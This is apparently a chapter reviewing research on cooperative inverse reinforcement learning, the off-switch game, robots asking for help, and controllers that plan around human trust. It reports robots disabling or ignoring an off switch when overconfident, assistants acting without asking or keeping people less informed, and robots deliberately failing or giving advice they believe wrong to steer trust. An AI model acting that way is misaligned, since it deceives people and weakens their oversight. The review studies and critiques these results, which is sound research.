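*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats the person and the robot as players in one game. Both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state, a_H and a_R are the person's and the robot's actions, and θ describes what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The robot starts with a belief about it and updates that belief after each of the person's actions. The person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, even though neither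 is rewarded directly for it, because a robot that knows θ can choose actions that increase the reward they share.

### A demonstration that costs a little

In one example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The person goes first and makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

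Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. The robot assumes that the person makes whatever is worth most in their own turn. If it sees two staples, it concludes that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5.

| Person makes | Value | Robot's estimate of θ | Robot makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 0.25 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
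| 1 of each | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

Compared with making two staples, making one of each loses 0.02 on the person's own turn but gains 4.1 from what the robot does next. If the robot already knew that θ was 0.49, it would make 50 of each regardless, and the person should make two staples. The person's best action therefore depends on both what the person wants and what the robot believes. With this robot, anyone whose θ lies between about 0.446 and 0.554 should make one of each.

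The example proves that an expert's demonstration is not always the best one to learn from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared the two kinds of demonstration in simulation, with 500 randomly chosen reward functions on a grid. Robots did better after a simulated teacher's demonstrations than after a simulated expert's. In the case they illustrate, the expert went straight to the most rewarding area and stayed there, while the teacher visited both rewarding areas, which gave the robot a better picture of the whole map. The teacher was a program that knew how the robot learned. They predict that experienced users will teach in this way, but they did not test this on people.

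### Interpreting an action as a lesson

A robot can learn more if it expects to be taught. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, combine the game with the noisily rational model:

P(a_H | s, b_R, a_R; θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, b_R, a_H, a_R; θ))

Here b_R is the robot's belief about θ. Q is the total reward the team can expect after the action, so it includes the benefit of a better-informed robot. The robot then updates its belief with the same formula:

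b_R′(θ) ∝ P(a_H | s, b_R, a_R; θ) · b_R(θ)

The value of a person's action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on why the person would choose that action. Fisac and colleagues work backwards from the end of the task to find a rule for choosing actions and a rule for interpreting them that are consistent with each other. They call a person who chooses actions this way pedagogic and a robot that interprets them this way pragmatic.

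In one simulated kitchen, the person wants soup but the robot believes they want salad, which needs spinach. The person waits instead of adding spinach. A robot that assumes the person is acting as if the robot already knew the recipe fails to work out what they want. The pragmatic robot infers that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach by now, and switches to soup.

With four possible recipes, the simulated teams made the right dish this often:

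| How reliably the person picks the best action | Person ignores the robot's learning, robot expects that | Person teaches, robot expects that |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Always | 71% | 100% |

These figures show the potential gain when the robot's model of the person is right, because the simulated people chose by exactly the rule the pragmatic robot assumed. The comparison also changed both the people's behavior and the robot's interpretation at once, so it doesn't show how much that interpretation would help with someone who teaches badly or not at all.

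Two players can also settle on any of several conventions. Fisac and colleagues imagine a person who presses a blue or a red button to request a blue or a red object. The blue button could equally well mean the red object, as long as both players knew. People tend to settle on matching colours, but that pairing has no mathematical advantage.

Finding these solutions takes a lot of computation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the game reduces to a POMDP with a single planner, but that planner has to choose what the person would do under every possible goal. With 5 possible actions and 10 possible goals, there are nearly 10 million such plans for a single step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) remove this exponential growth in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by using the fact that the person already knows everything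 the robot doesn't. Their method also allows for people who are not perfectly rational. In the larger problems it can solve, the simulated people still teach.

### When the robot expects a lesson and doesn't get one

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) studied what happens if a robot is wrong about whether a person is teaching it. They call people who just do the task literal. A literal robot assumes people are literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes they are teaching.

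In one example, a robot watches someone walk to a goal and tries to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a person who is teaching always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of one half that grass is allowed, then sees the person take the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, lowers that probability to one third. A pedagogic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, lowers it to zero.

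Suppose the robot can then take a shortcut across the grass, which is worth 3 if grass is allowed and −1 if it isn't. The literal robot puts the probability that grass is allowed at one third, so the shortcut is worth 1/3 on average and the robot takes it. The pedagogic robot takes it only after seeing the person walk on the grass.

| Average reward | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
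| Literal person | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Teaching person | 1.00 | 1.50 |

Of the four pairings of a teaching or literal person with a pedagogic or literal robot, the teacher with the pedagogic robot does best, and the literal person with the pedagogic robot does worst. Milli and Dragan prove that this ranking holds, allowing for ties, in every game with a shared reward. A teacher does at least as well with a pedagogic robot as with a literal one, because the pedagogic robot is the best partner for a teacher. With a literal robot, a teacher does at least as well as a literal person, because teaching never makes a literal robot do worse. A literal person does at least as well with a literal robot as with a pedagogic one, because the literal robot is the best partner for a literal person.

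The theorem makes the literal robot the safer choice if the designer doesn't know which kind of person will use it. It doesn't show how often people teach, or whether they teach in the way the robot expects. Milli and Dragan examined both questions using an earlier experiment by Ho and colleagues, in which 60 people moved through grids of coloured tiles towards a goal. Each of three colours was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, which gives eight possible reward functions. One group earned points only for their own moves. The other group was told that another person would learn from their demonstration, and that they would also earn that person's points.

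The pedagogic robot inferred the reward function significantly less accurately from literal people than the literal robot did from people who were trying to teach. Even with people who were trying to teach, the pedagogic robot was slightly less accurate than the literal one, though not significantly. In simulations where people followed the model of teaching exactly, the pedagogic robot did better than the literal one.

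Part of the explanation may be that some people who were asked to teach didn't. For 30 per cent of those asked, the literal model fit better than the teaching model. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mix of people, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90 per cent, but the robot was still more accurate than the literal one. Real teachers must therefore differ from the model in other ways.

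Giving the robot a model that predicted people's moves better didn't improve its inferences either. Milli and Dragan prove this can happen by constructing a set of nine observations. There, one goal is twice as common as the other, but the robot assumes they are equally common. The worse model helps only because its error offsets the error in the robot's starting belief, so the proof doesn't explain what went wrong on the grids. The participants also believed they were teaching a person, and they may demonstrate differently for a robot whose learning they find harder to imagine.

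### When a robot should let itself be switched off

A person who stops a robot also gives it information about what they want. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) model a robot that is considering an action but doesn't know U, the action's value to the person. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or defer by announcing the action and waiting for the person to allow it or press the off switch. The robot's only aim is to maximise value for the person.

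Suppose the robot thinks that U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2. If the robot leaves the switch alone and defers, a person who judges perfectly will allow the action if it is good and press the switch if it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, or 4 more than acting at once. The paper proves that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

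Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision at a rate ε, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − ε) − 0.4 × 10 × ε = 6 − 10ε

This is more than 2 only if ε is below 0.4. If p is the probability that the action is good, acting is worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth 10p − 10ε. For p above a half, the robot should defer only if ε is below 1 − p, which means the person is wrong less often than the robot expects to be.

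| Robot's belief that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.80 | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 1.00 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is certain will defer only to someone who never makes mistakes. This is harmless if its certainty is justified. But if the robot puts p at 0.95 when the evidence supports only 0.6, it will override a person who is wrong 10 per cent of the time and get an average payoff of 2, when deferring would have given it 5.

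People's mistakes are usually more common when little is at stake, as in the noisily rational model. For that case, and for a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring is

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if the switch went off at random, for instance because of lightning. The first term makes up for that loss if the robot is uncertain and the person's decisions follow the value of the action closely enough. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler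 an off switch.

In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, so designers can't solve the problem by making robots as unsure as possible. Excess uncertainty did more damage when the robot had more actions to choose from.

Later work extends the result to other kinds of human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows the robot any belief and the person any pattern of irrationality, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) have the person send messages about their preferences, and conclude that the machine will refrain from disabling its off switch only if it is uncertain about what the person values.

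All of this assumes that the robot aims at the person's good and calculates correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, investigate, and decide for itself.

### When the robot knows something the person doesn't

In the original game, the person knows everything that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption. In their example, a person asks an AI assistant to delete some files. Only the person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these values,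 and not running it is worth 0:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the person learns nothing about the code from being asked. They refuse on version 1.0 because running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0 because it is worth +2 on average. Together, the person and the assistant earn 1 on average.

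They can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person then knows that a request means modern code, so they refuse on version 1.0 and agree on 2.0. This gives an average payoff of (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75, the most the pair can achieve. The assistant acts without asking half the time, even though the person is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

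The assistant's silence is useful here because the assistant has no other way to tell the person which code it has. If it could name the code in its request, the person could make every decision and the pair would earn 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that a side can safely make all the decisions if it knows everything the other knows, and that a side can leave the decisions to the other if it can pass on everything it has seen.

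Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always asks if the person can see only the first digit of the version number. If the person can see the whole number, the best plan is for the assistant to run one kind of code without asking. The average reward rises from 1 to 1.33, but the person makes fewer of the decisions. Giving the assistant a larger vocabulary can also make it defer less, as long as it still can't tell the person everything.

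These results show that such cases exist, but Garber and colleagues leave open how common they are. The cases are a concern even though the person gets more of what they want in each one, because a reward function may leave out some of what people care about. An assistant that maximises it by skipping the question may therefore skip one that mattered.

In the example, the person must also work out why they are being asked. Someone who doesn't work this out may be worse off with more information. Garber and colleagues show that an assistant helping such a person could then have a reason to keep them less informed.

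### Deciding when to ask

A question can offer a person more options than the yes or no of an off switch. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method for robots that plan with a large language model. If a robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter, it should ask which bowl the person means.

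The model lists four possible next steps, and KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability. These probabilities may be badly calibrated, so KnowNo sets its threshold by conformal prediction. The designers collect example situations in which they know the right option, and record the probability the model gave that option in each. With 19 examples and a target of 85 per cent, the threshold is the third-lowest of those probabilities. In a new situation of the same kind, the right option will reach the threshold at least 85 per cent of the time, however poor the model's probabilities are.

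Suppose the threshold is 0.25. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, both exceed it and the robot asks which to use. If it gives them 0.80 and 0.15, the robot picks the plastic bowl. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and a stricter threshold so the guarantee would hold with 99 per cent confidence for the particular examples they collected.

In one experiment with KnowNo, a robot arm sorted toy food according to preferences that it knew only in part. With a target success rate of 75 per cent, it planned correctly in 76 per cent of trials, compared with 41 per cent when it never asked for help. But it asked at 58 per cent of steps, and at least once in 92 per cent of trials. A simpler method with the same planning success asked at 72 per cent of steps. With a weaker language model, KnowNo still met its target in a kitchen task, but had to ask in 86 per cent of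 cases. The language models in Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle, which decided when to ask, asked far less often.

The guarantee covers the robot's list of options and assumes the person always picks the right one. Suppose the target success rate is 85 per cent, the robot asks in 67 per cent of cases, and people answer wrongly 10 per cent of the time. The guaranteed rate then drops to about 78 per cent. Ren and colleagues assumed faithful answers in their experiments, so their results are evidence about the robot's questions but not about how people respond to them. The guarantee also assumes the robot has identified the objects correctly and can carry out its plan. *LBAP* (2024) addresses part of this gap by combining the language model's confidence with an estimate of whether each action is feasible.

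### What a question costs

The off-switch game leaves out the time a person spends answering the robot. When the robot in the earlier example is 95 per cent sure, deferring even to a perfect judge gains only 0.5, so a question isn't worth asking if the time it takes is worth more than that. Garber and colleagues credit Freedman and Gleave with showing in 2022 that the game's main results depend on assuming that feedback takes no time or effort.

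Robots can sometimes learn what a person wants without interrupting them to ask. The kitchen robot, for example, waited to see whether its partner was making salad or stew. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI agent repeatedly chooses whether to act or ask, and the off-switch game is the special case with a single step. The agent's reason to ask comes from rewards that it learns, so it doesn't need to be uncertain about the person's goals. Designers can therefore directly control how often it asks, but its caution depends on their getting those rewards right.

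Repeated questions can also make the answers worse. In the off-switch example, suppose a person wrongly stops good actions at a rate e₁ and wrongly allows bad ones at a rate e₂. Deferring is then worth

6 − 6e₁ − 4e₂

Someone who approves everything has e₁ = 0 and e₂ = 1, which gives 2, the same as the robot would get by acting without asking. In Anthropic's test with a planted dangerous command, the refusal rate fell from about 17 to about 5 per cent over a long session. If people stopped bad actions at those rates and never stopped good ones, the robot would gain 0.68 by asking early on and 0.20 by asking later. If asking a question also took 0.5 off the robot's total, it would be worth asking at first but not by the end.

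A robot that assumed a fixed error rate would miss this change and keep asking. If each question makes the person a little less careful with the next, the robot would also overlook how its early questions make later answers less reliable. In that case, the best policy might be to save questions for the decisions where a mistake would do the most harm, even if some other decisions would be worth asking about on their own.

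Anthropic's testers were approving commands, though, and could default to clicking "yes". A person choosing between two bowls has no such default, so their answers may stay more accurate over a long session. Researchers could test this by mixing questions with known answers into a day's work with a household robot and comparing people's error rates on the fifth question and the fiftieth.

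## Controllers that plan around a person's trust

A robot that saves its questions for the most important decisions plans around how its behaviour will affect the person's later answers. Some controllers plan around trust in the same way. They estimate how much the person trusts the robot, predict how each possible action would change that trust and what the person would do next, and choose the action with the best expected result over the whole task.

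### From trust to intervention and back

The table-clearing robot of Chen and colleagues uses a controller of this kind, the trust-POMDP. Its model of the person has two parts. The first describes how trust θ, on a scale from 1 to 7, changes after an outcome e:

θ′ is drawn from N(α_e · θ + β_e, σ_e²)

N is a normal distribution with the mean and variance in the brackets. There are nine outcomes, one for each combination of object type and result (success, failure or intervention), and each has its own α, β and σ. Because α multiplies the current level of trust, a failure can lower trust more in a trusting person than in a doubtful one.

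The second part turns trust into a choice. With S(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which converts any number into one between 0 and 1,

b_j = S(γ_j · θ + η_j)

P(person leaves object j to the robot) = S(b_j · G_j − (1 − b_j) · L_j)

Here b_j is the person's belief that the robot can handle object j, and γ_j sets how strongly trust affects that belief. The choice follows the noisily rational rule with β = 1, using a gain G_j and a loss L_j for each object.

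The robot keeps a probability for each level of trust and updates it by Bayes' rule after each choice the person makes. It then uses the first equation to predict how the outcome has changed the person's trust. It has no access to the person's questionnaire answers.

Chen and colleagues learned the coefficients from 222 online participants, after excluding nine for inattention or missing data. Participants watched videos of the robot reaching for objects, chose whether to step in, and answered four questions about their trust after each object. The robot always succeeded in one round of data collection and usually failed in another. Trust rose after successes, fell after failures, and stayed level or dipped slightly when the person stepped in. Failures lowered trust most in people who had trusted the robot most.

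The evidence that trust affected people's choices is weaker. The model with trust had a log-likelihood of −153.37, compared with −156.40 for a model that ignores trust and has a fixed belief about each object (higher is better). This is an improvement of 3.0, but the model with trust has at least three more parameters. By the standard likelihood-ratio test, three extra parameters would have to improve the log-likelihood by about 3.9 to be significant at the 5 per cent level.

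### Why the bottles come first

An example with invented coefficients shows why the order of the objects matters. Suppose a person's trust, θ, starts at 4 and changes to 0.9θ + 1 after each bottle the robot clears, and their belief about the glass is S(0.8θ − 2.4). The person leaves every bottle to the robot, and the robot never fails.

| Bottles cleared so far | Trust | Belief that the robot can handle the glass | Chance that the person leaves the glass to it | Average points from the glass |
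|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 0.69 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 0.78 | 60% | 1.8 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 0.85 | 76% | 2.3 |
| 3 | 5.6 | 0.89 | 84% | 2.5 |

Leaving the glass until after the bottles gains 1.5 points on average and has almost no downside. In Chen and colleagues' sample run, the robot moves the three bottles, then the can, then the glass.

They compared this controller with one that assumed people's beliefs never change. For that controller, the order of the objects mattered only because a discount factor of 0.99 made points slightly less valuable with each step. It therefore started with the most valuable object, the glass, followed by the can and the bottles.

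The robot always succeeded in both experiments. The online participants again watched videos, while those in the laboratory could press a button to stop a real arm.

| | Online | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| People with the trust-POMDP | 101 | 10 |
| People with the comparison robot | 100 | 10 |
| Reduction in interventions on the can | 54% | 100% |
| Reduction in interventions on the glass | 31% | 71% |
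| Gain in total score, in standard deviations | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| p-value for the score | 0.006 | 0.004 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the larger effect in the laboratory to people paying more attention to a real robot. But with ten people in each group, a rough 95 per cent interval for the laboratory effect runs from 0.5 to 2.5, so the true difference between the two settings could be small.

These results are good evidence that the order matters, but they don't show that the robot needs to estimate each person's trust. A robot with a fixed rule of moving easy objects first would have moved them in much the same order. Comparing the trust-POMDP with that rule would show how much estimating trust helps.

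Average trust also changed similarly with both robots, although people stopped the comparison robot more often. One reason may be that early successes raised trust more than later ones, so people who let the comparison robot take the glass first gained a lot of trust at once. Chen and colleagues refitted the equations to the laboratory ratings, with separate coefficients for the first two moves and the last three. The resulting plan moved the can second, because a success with it raised trust more if it came early. They did not test this plan on people.

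### When dropping a bottle on purpose pays

Chen and colleagues also considered a robot that drops the glass nine times in ten. Letting it try is worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points on average, so the person should step in. If the robot can't fail on purpose, the planner has it reach for the glass first, while the person's trust is low and they are most likely to stop it.

The plan changed when the researchers let the robot fail on purpose and cut the value of clearing a bottle from 1 point to 0.3. The robot now starts with the can to find out how much the person trusts it. If the person leaves the can to the robot, their trust is probably high. The robot then drops the bottles deliberately to lower that trust, and reaches for the glass last. If the person takes the can, their trust is probably low already, so the robot has no need to drop anything before it tries the glass. (One passage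 in the paper swaps these two responses, but the sample runs follow the version given here.)

Dropping all three bottles gives up at most 0.9 points. Since each attempt at the glass loses 7.8 points on average, the drops are worthwhile if they make the person at least 12 percentage points more likely to take the glass. At the bottles' original value of 1 point each, the required increase would be 38 percentage points, so the lower value makes deliberate failure much more attractive.

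The paper's abstract mentions deliberate failure alongside the human experiments, but Chen and colleagues tested this policy only in simulation. Over 10,000 simulated runs it scored −1.33 on average, compared with −1.67 for a planner that maximised trust. The difference is statistically clear but is only a tenth of a standard deviation. The comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of deliberately dropping bottles, which would require testing the policy against a planner that maximises the score but cannot fail on purpose.

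The robot in these simulations also has to attempt every object. If it could leave the glass for the person, it would score 0 for the glass instead of risking −9, and it could clear the bottles properly. The case for deliberate failure therefore depends on the robot having no simpler way to refuse or warn.

### Choosing how much to explain

*Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) presents a controller that influences a person's trust by changing how much a robot explains. In the online task, a person searches 15 buildings as fast as possible. Before each search, a robot reports whether there are gunmen inside and recommends light or heavy armour. Searching takes 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy, but meeting gunmen in light armour causes an injury that takes another 20 seconds to recover from. Half the buildings contain gunmen, and the robot is right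 70 per cent of the time.

At low transparency, the robot gives only its report and recommendation. Medium transparency adds a bar showing how much danger its sensor detects, and high transparency adds seven thermal images from inside the building. The controller uses a POMDP to choose among the three levels.

| Part of the model | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Hidden state | Trust (low or high) and workload (low or high) |
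| Inputs | The recommendation, whether the previous one was right, and the level of transparency |
| Observations | Whether the person follows the advice, and how long they take to decide |
| Reward | Minus the seconds lost to armour and injury, and minus the seconds spent deciding |

The POMDP formally counts all three inputs as actions, but the controller can set only the transparency. Its objective is

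R = ζ · R_decision + (1 − ζ) · R_time

where R_decision covers the seconds lost to armour and injury, R_time covers the seconds spent deciding, and ζ sets their relative importance.

Akash and colleagues fitted the model to data from 196 people who had completed a mission at each level. In the fitted model, people follow the advice 97.9 per cent of the time when trust is high and reject it 99.7 per cent of the time when trust is low, so "trust" here is almost the same as agreeing with the robot. Workload is easier to distinguish from behaviour. People take about 0.7 seconds to decide when workload is low and 3.0 seconds when it is high, but the decision times overlap a lot.

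More transparency usually makes a person with a low workload more likely to move to a high one. When workload is already high, high transparency is the most likely of the three levels to keep it high, and medium transparency is more likely than low to reduce it. Akash and colleagues suggest that low transparency, which gives only a recommendation, leaves people confused about what to do.

The benefit of the extra information depends on what the robot recommends. If it wrongly recommends heavy armour, following the advice wastes only 4 seconds, so there is little reason to study the images. If it wrongly recommends light armour, following the advice leads to an injury. At ζ = 0.5, a second of thinking counts as much as a second lost to armour or injury, and the controller never uses high transparency. At ζ = 0.91, a second lost to armour or injury counts about ten times as much as a second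 of thinking, and the controller shows the images when the person is very likely to trust the robot and might otherwise follow wrong advice.

The images may help for a reason that has little to do with trust. When the robot recommends light armour, there is still a 30 per cent chance of gunmen. Following the advice then costs 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds on average, while heavy armour always costs 7. Someone who knew the robot's accuracy but had no other information should wear heavy armour in every building, whatever the robot recommended. The images let people pick out the buildings where light armour is safe, and this would be useful at any level of trust. (The researchers did not tell participants how often the robot was wrong.)

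They then tested the controller on two more groups, of 100 and 97 people, with ζ at 0.5, 0.91 and 0.95. At all three settings, people made better but slower decisions than with fixed low transparency, and faster but worse decisions than with fixed high transparency. Compared with fixed medium transparency, the controller with ζ = 0.91 improved decisions but slowed people down.

The controller therefore lets designers choose between speed and accuracy, but it did not beat the best fixed setting on either. Showing the images for a random selection of buildings could produce a similar compromise. Comparing the controller with a random one, using each level equally often, would show whether tracking trust and workload adds anything. The model also comes from missions in which transparency stayed constant, so it leaves out any effect of changing the display between buildings.

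### When asking for help affects trust

A robot that asks for help gives up the chance to finish a task alone, but it avoids a failure that could damage trust. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) studied this choice with a simulated robot that collects objects from shelves. For each object, the robot can try alone or ask its supervisor to steer the arm. If it tries alone, the supervisor can interrupt and take over.

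The team scores 3 points if the robot succeeds alone, 1 if it asks for help, 0 if the supervisor interrupts and −4 if the robot fails. The robot succeeds with 97 per cent of easy objects and 75 per cent of hard ones, which have obstacles in the way.

The researchers fitted a model with two levels of trust to data from 33 people, who each supervised a robot through 71 attempts or requests for help. In the model, supervisors let the robot try with hard objects 94 per cent of the time when their trust is high and 43 per cent when it is low. They almost always let it try with easy objects.

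| Event | Chance that low trust becomes high | Chance that high trust becomes low |
|---|---|---|
| Success with an easy object | 0% | 0% |
| Success with a hard object | 64% | 0% |
| Failure with an easy object | 0% | 71% |
| Failure with a hard object | 12% | 33% |
| Asking for help with an easy object | 0% | 0% |
| Asking for help with a hard object | 13% | 0% |

Easy successes did nothing to restore trust here, but clearing bottles raised it in Chen and colleagues' task. Perhaps people who have just met a robot learn something from an easy success, while people who have seen it fail at hard jobs want to see it succeed at one. If so, starting with easy jobs might be a good way to introduce a robot but a poor way to win back trust. The two models also measure trust differently, so a direct test would need both situations in one experiment.

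Mangalindan and colleagues suggest that asking for help with hard objects may build trust because it makes the robot seem careful. They estimate this effect at 13 per cent, with a standard error of 17 percentage points, so the data are also compatible with no effect.

The best policy in their model never asks for help with an easy object. With a hard one, it asks unless the probability that the supervisor's trust is high exceeds about 0.73. This threshold is easy to reproduce. A hard attempt that the supervisor allows is worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 on average. Allowing for interruptions, trying is worth 0.94 × 1.25 = 1.18 if trust is high and 0.43 × 1.25 = 0.54 if it is low. Asking is worth 1. If b is the probability of high trust, trying is the better choice when

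0.54 + 0.64b > 1

which also gives a threshold of about 0.73. This calculation leaves out any effect on later trust, so a robot that considered only the current object would follow almost the same rule. The robot benefits from estimating trust, but in this task it gains little from planning how to change it. Asking protects trust from a failure, but trying gives the robot a chance to restore trust through a success, and the two effects may roughly cancel.

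Eighteen new people then supervised two versions of the robot, one that accounted for trust and one that ignored it, with 40 objects for each version. The median score was 84 with the trust-aware version and 69 with the other (p = 0.0007). Participants also gave the trust-aware version a higher trust score afterwards (50.7 against 44.9, p = 0.034).

The version that ignored trust never asked for help. It calculated that trying a hard object was worth 1.02 and asking was worth 1, so it narrowly favored trying. Some of the trust-aware robot's advantage may therefore come simply from asking for help, rather than from choosing when to ask. A robot that asked equally often, but about randomly chosen hard objects, would be a better comparison.

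The 15-point gap is also larger than the model predicts. By the researchers' figures, a robot that never asks should average about 76 points, and even one that the supervisor never interrupts should average only about 81. Part of the gap may be due to chance, because the robot's successes were random. Supervisors may also have interrupted the version that never asked more often than expected.

### If distrustful people do the opposite

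All these controllers depend on an assumption about what people do when they distrust the robot. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) tests two such assumptions by simulating a robot that advises a person whether to wear protective gear at each of 15 sites. In both models, the person follows the advice with a probability equal to their trust. When they don't follow it, they decide from their own information about the danger in the disuse model, and do the opposite of what the robot recommends in the reverse-psychology model.

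Suppose trust is one third, the robot estimates a 0.9 chance of a threat, and someone using their own judgement would wear the gear 60 per cent of the time. With the paper's penalties for injury and delay, the average penalty is 59.9 with the gear and 99.6 without it.

| Robot's advice | Average cost if distrustful people do the opposite | Average cost if they use their own judgement |
|---|---|---|
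| Wear the gear | 86.4 | 70.5 |
| Don't wear it | 73.1 | 83.7 |

Under the reverse-psychology model, the robot does better by giving advice that is wrong by its own estimate. The person will probably find a threat at the site and trust the robot less afterwards. With the starting values that Guo and colleagues used for a distrustful person, one piece of wrong advice lowers trust from 0.33 to 0.29, which makes the next piece more likely to work. A planner that looks ahead therefore chooses advice that lowers trust. Under the disuse model, wrong advice never helps, because it only removes the chance that the person will follow good advice.

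To correct the manipulation, the researchers add a reward for gaining trust:

R_t(k) = R_m(k) + λ(k) · 1(trust rises at site k)

The robot earns the task reward R_m, plus a bonus of λ(k) = 80 / (1 + e^(0.5k)) if trust rises, which happens when its advice turns out to be right. The bonus falls from 30 at the first site to 0.04 at the last. In the example, honest advice at the first site earns an average bonus of 27 and false advice earns 3. That difference of 24 is more than the 13 in task reward that the robot would gain from false advice.

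The simulations below start with trust at one third and use a robot with accurate sensors. Scores are negative, and those closer to zero are better.

| Robot's assumption about distrustful people | Reward | Score if people do the opposite | Score if they use their own judgement | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They do the opposite | Task only | −768 | −809 | 0.22 |
| They do the opposite | Task and trust | −833 | −763 | 0.35 |
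| They use their own judgement | Task only | −878 | −711 | 0.48 |

If people who distrust the robot really do the opposite of what it advises, the correction lowers the team's score by 65 points. It raises the score by 46 if they use their own judgement instead, because manipulation doesn't work on them. When trust started at two thirds, the correction made almost no difference to the score. It also doesn't prevent manipulation at the last site, where the bonus is close to zero, so the robot again gives false advice to someone who distrusts it.

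Guo and colleagues based the reverse-psychology model on reports about how people treat one another, and did not test whether people treat robots the same way. If few people do, a simpler remedy is to use the disuse model, which gives the robot no reason to manipulate anyone. Researchers could test this by giving people advice from an unreliable robot along with some weak evidence of their own. People who distrust the robot should choose the same way whatever it recommends if the disuse model is right, but should be more likely to do the opposite of what it recommends if the reverse-psychology model is right.

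### Whether a robot should steer trust

The most obvious objection to these methods is that they can deceive people. A robot that drops a bottle on purpose gives the person false evidence about its grip. Chen and colleagues assume that people do not expect the robot to deceive them, so their method takes advantage of people's good faith. Deception may also backfire. Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi (2023), in *ToP-ToM*, simulated a card game in which a robot advises its teammate whether to accuse an opponent of cheating. When they rewarded the robot only for the team's results, it learned to give false advice to a teammate who distrusted it. They warn that if a person discovers the deception, their trust in the robot will collapse.

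This warning is plausible, but the simulation can't confirm it. Trust in the card game depends only on whether the robot's advice was right when the teammate made an accusation, so a teammate who realises that the robot was wrong on purpose reacts the same way as one who thinks it made a mistake. Researchers could test the warning on people by giving everyone the same bad advice and telling half of them that it was deliberate.

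Chen and colleagues argue that steering people's trust is justified because it brings that trust into line with what the robot can do. Someone who expects the robot to handle a glass safely, when it will drop the glass nine times in ten, is better off trusting it less. They also argue that a warning may not be enough. Tesla tells drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, but a driver whose car has performed well for thousands of miles may ignore the instruction.

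Deliberate failure doesn't fully meet that standard. Dropping the bottles gives the person a more accurate belief about whether the robot can handle the glass, but it also makes them doubt that the robot can handle bottles, which it can. A single trust score hides this because it combines both beliefs.

The planners' objectives don't include matching trust to ability either. They reward results, and a planner can get better results when trust is too low. In Guo, Shi and Yang's simulations, the manipulative robot lowered trust to 0.22 even though its sensors were accurate. A designer could add a penalty for the gap between how likely the person thinks the robot is to succeed at each task and its true success rate. The robot would then lose reward for failing with a bottle on purpose, even if doing so protected the glass.

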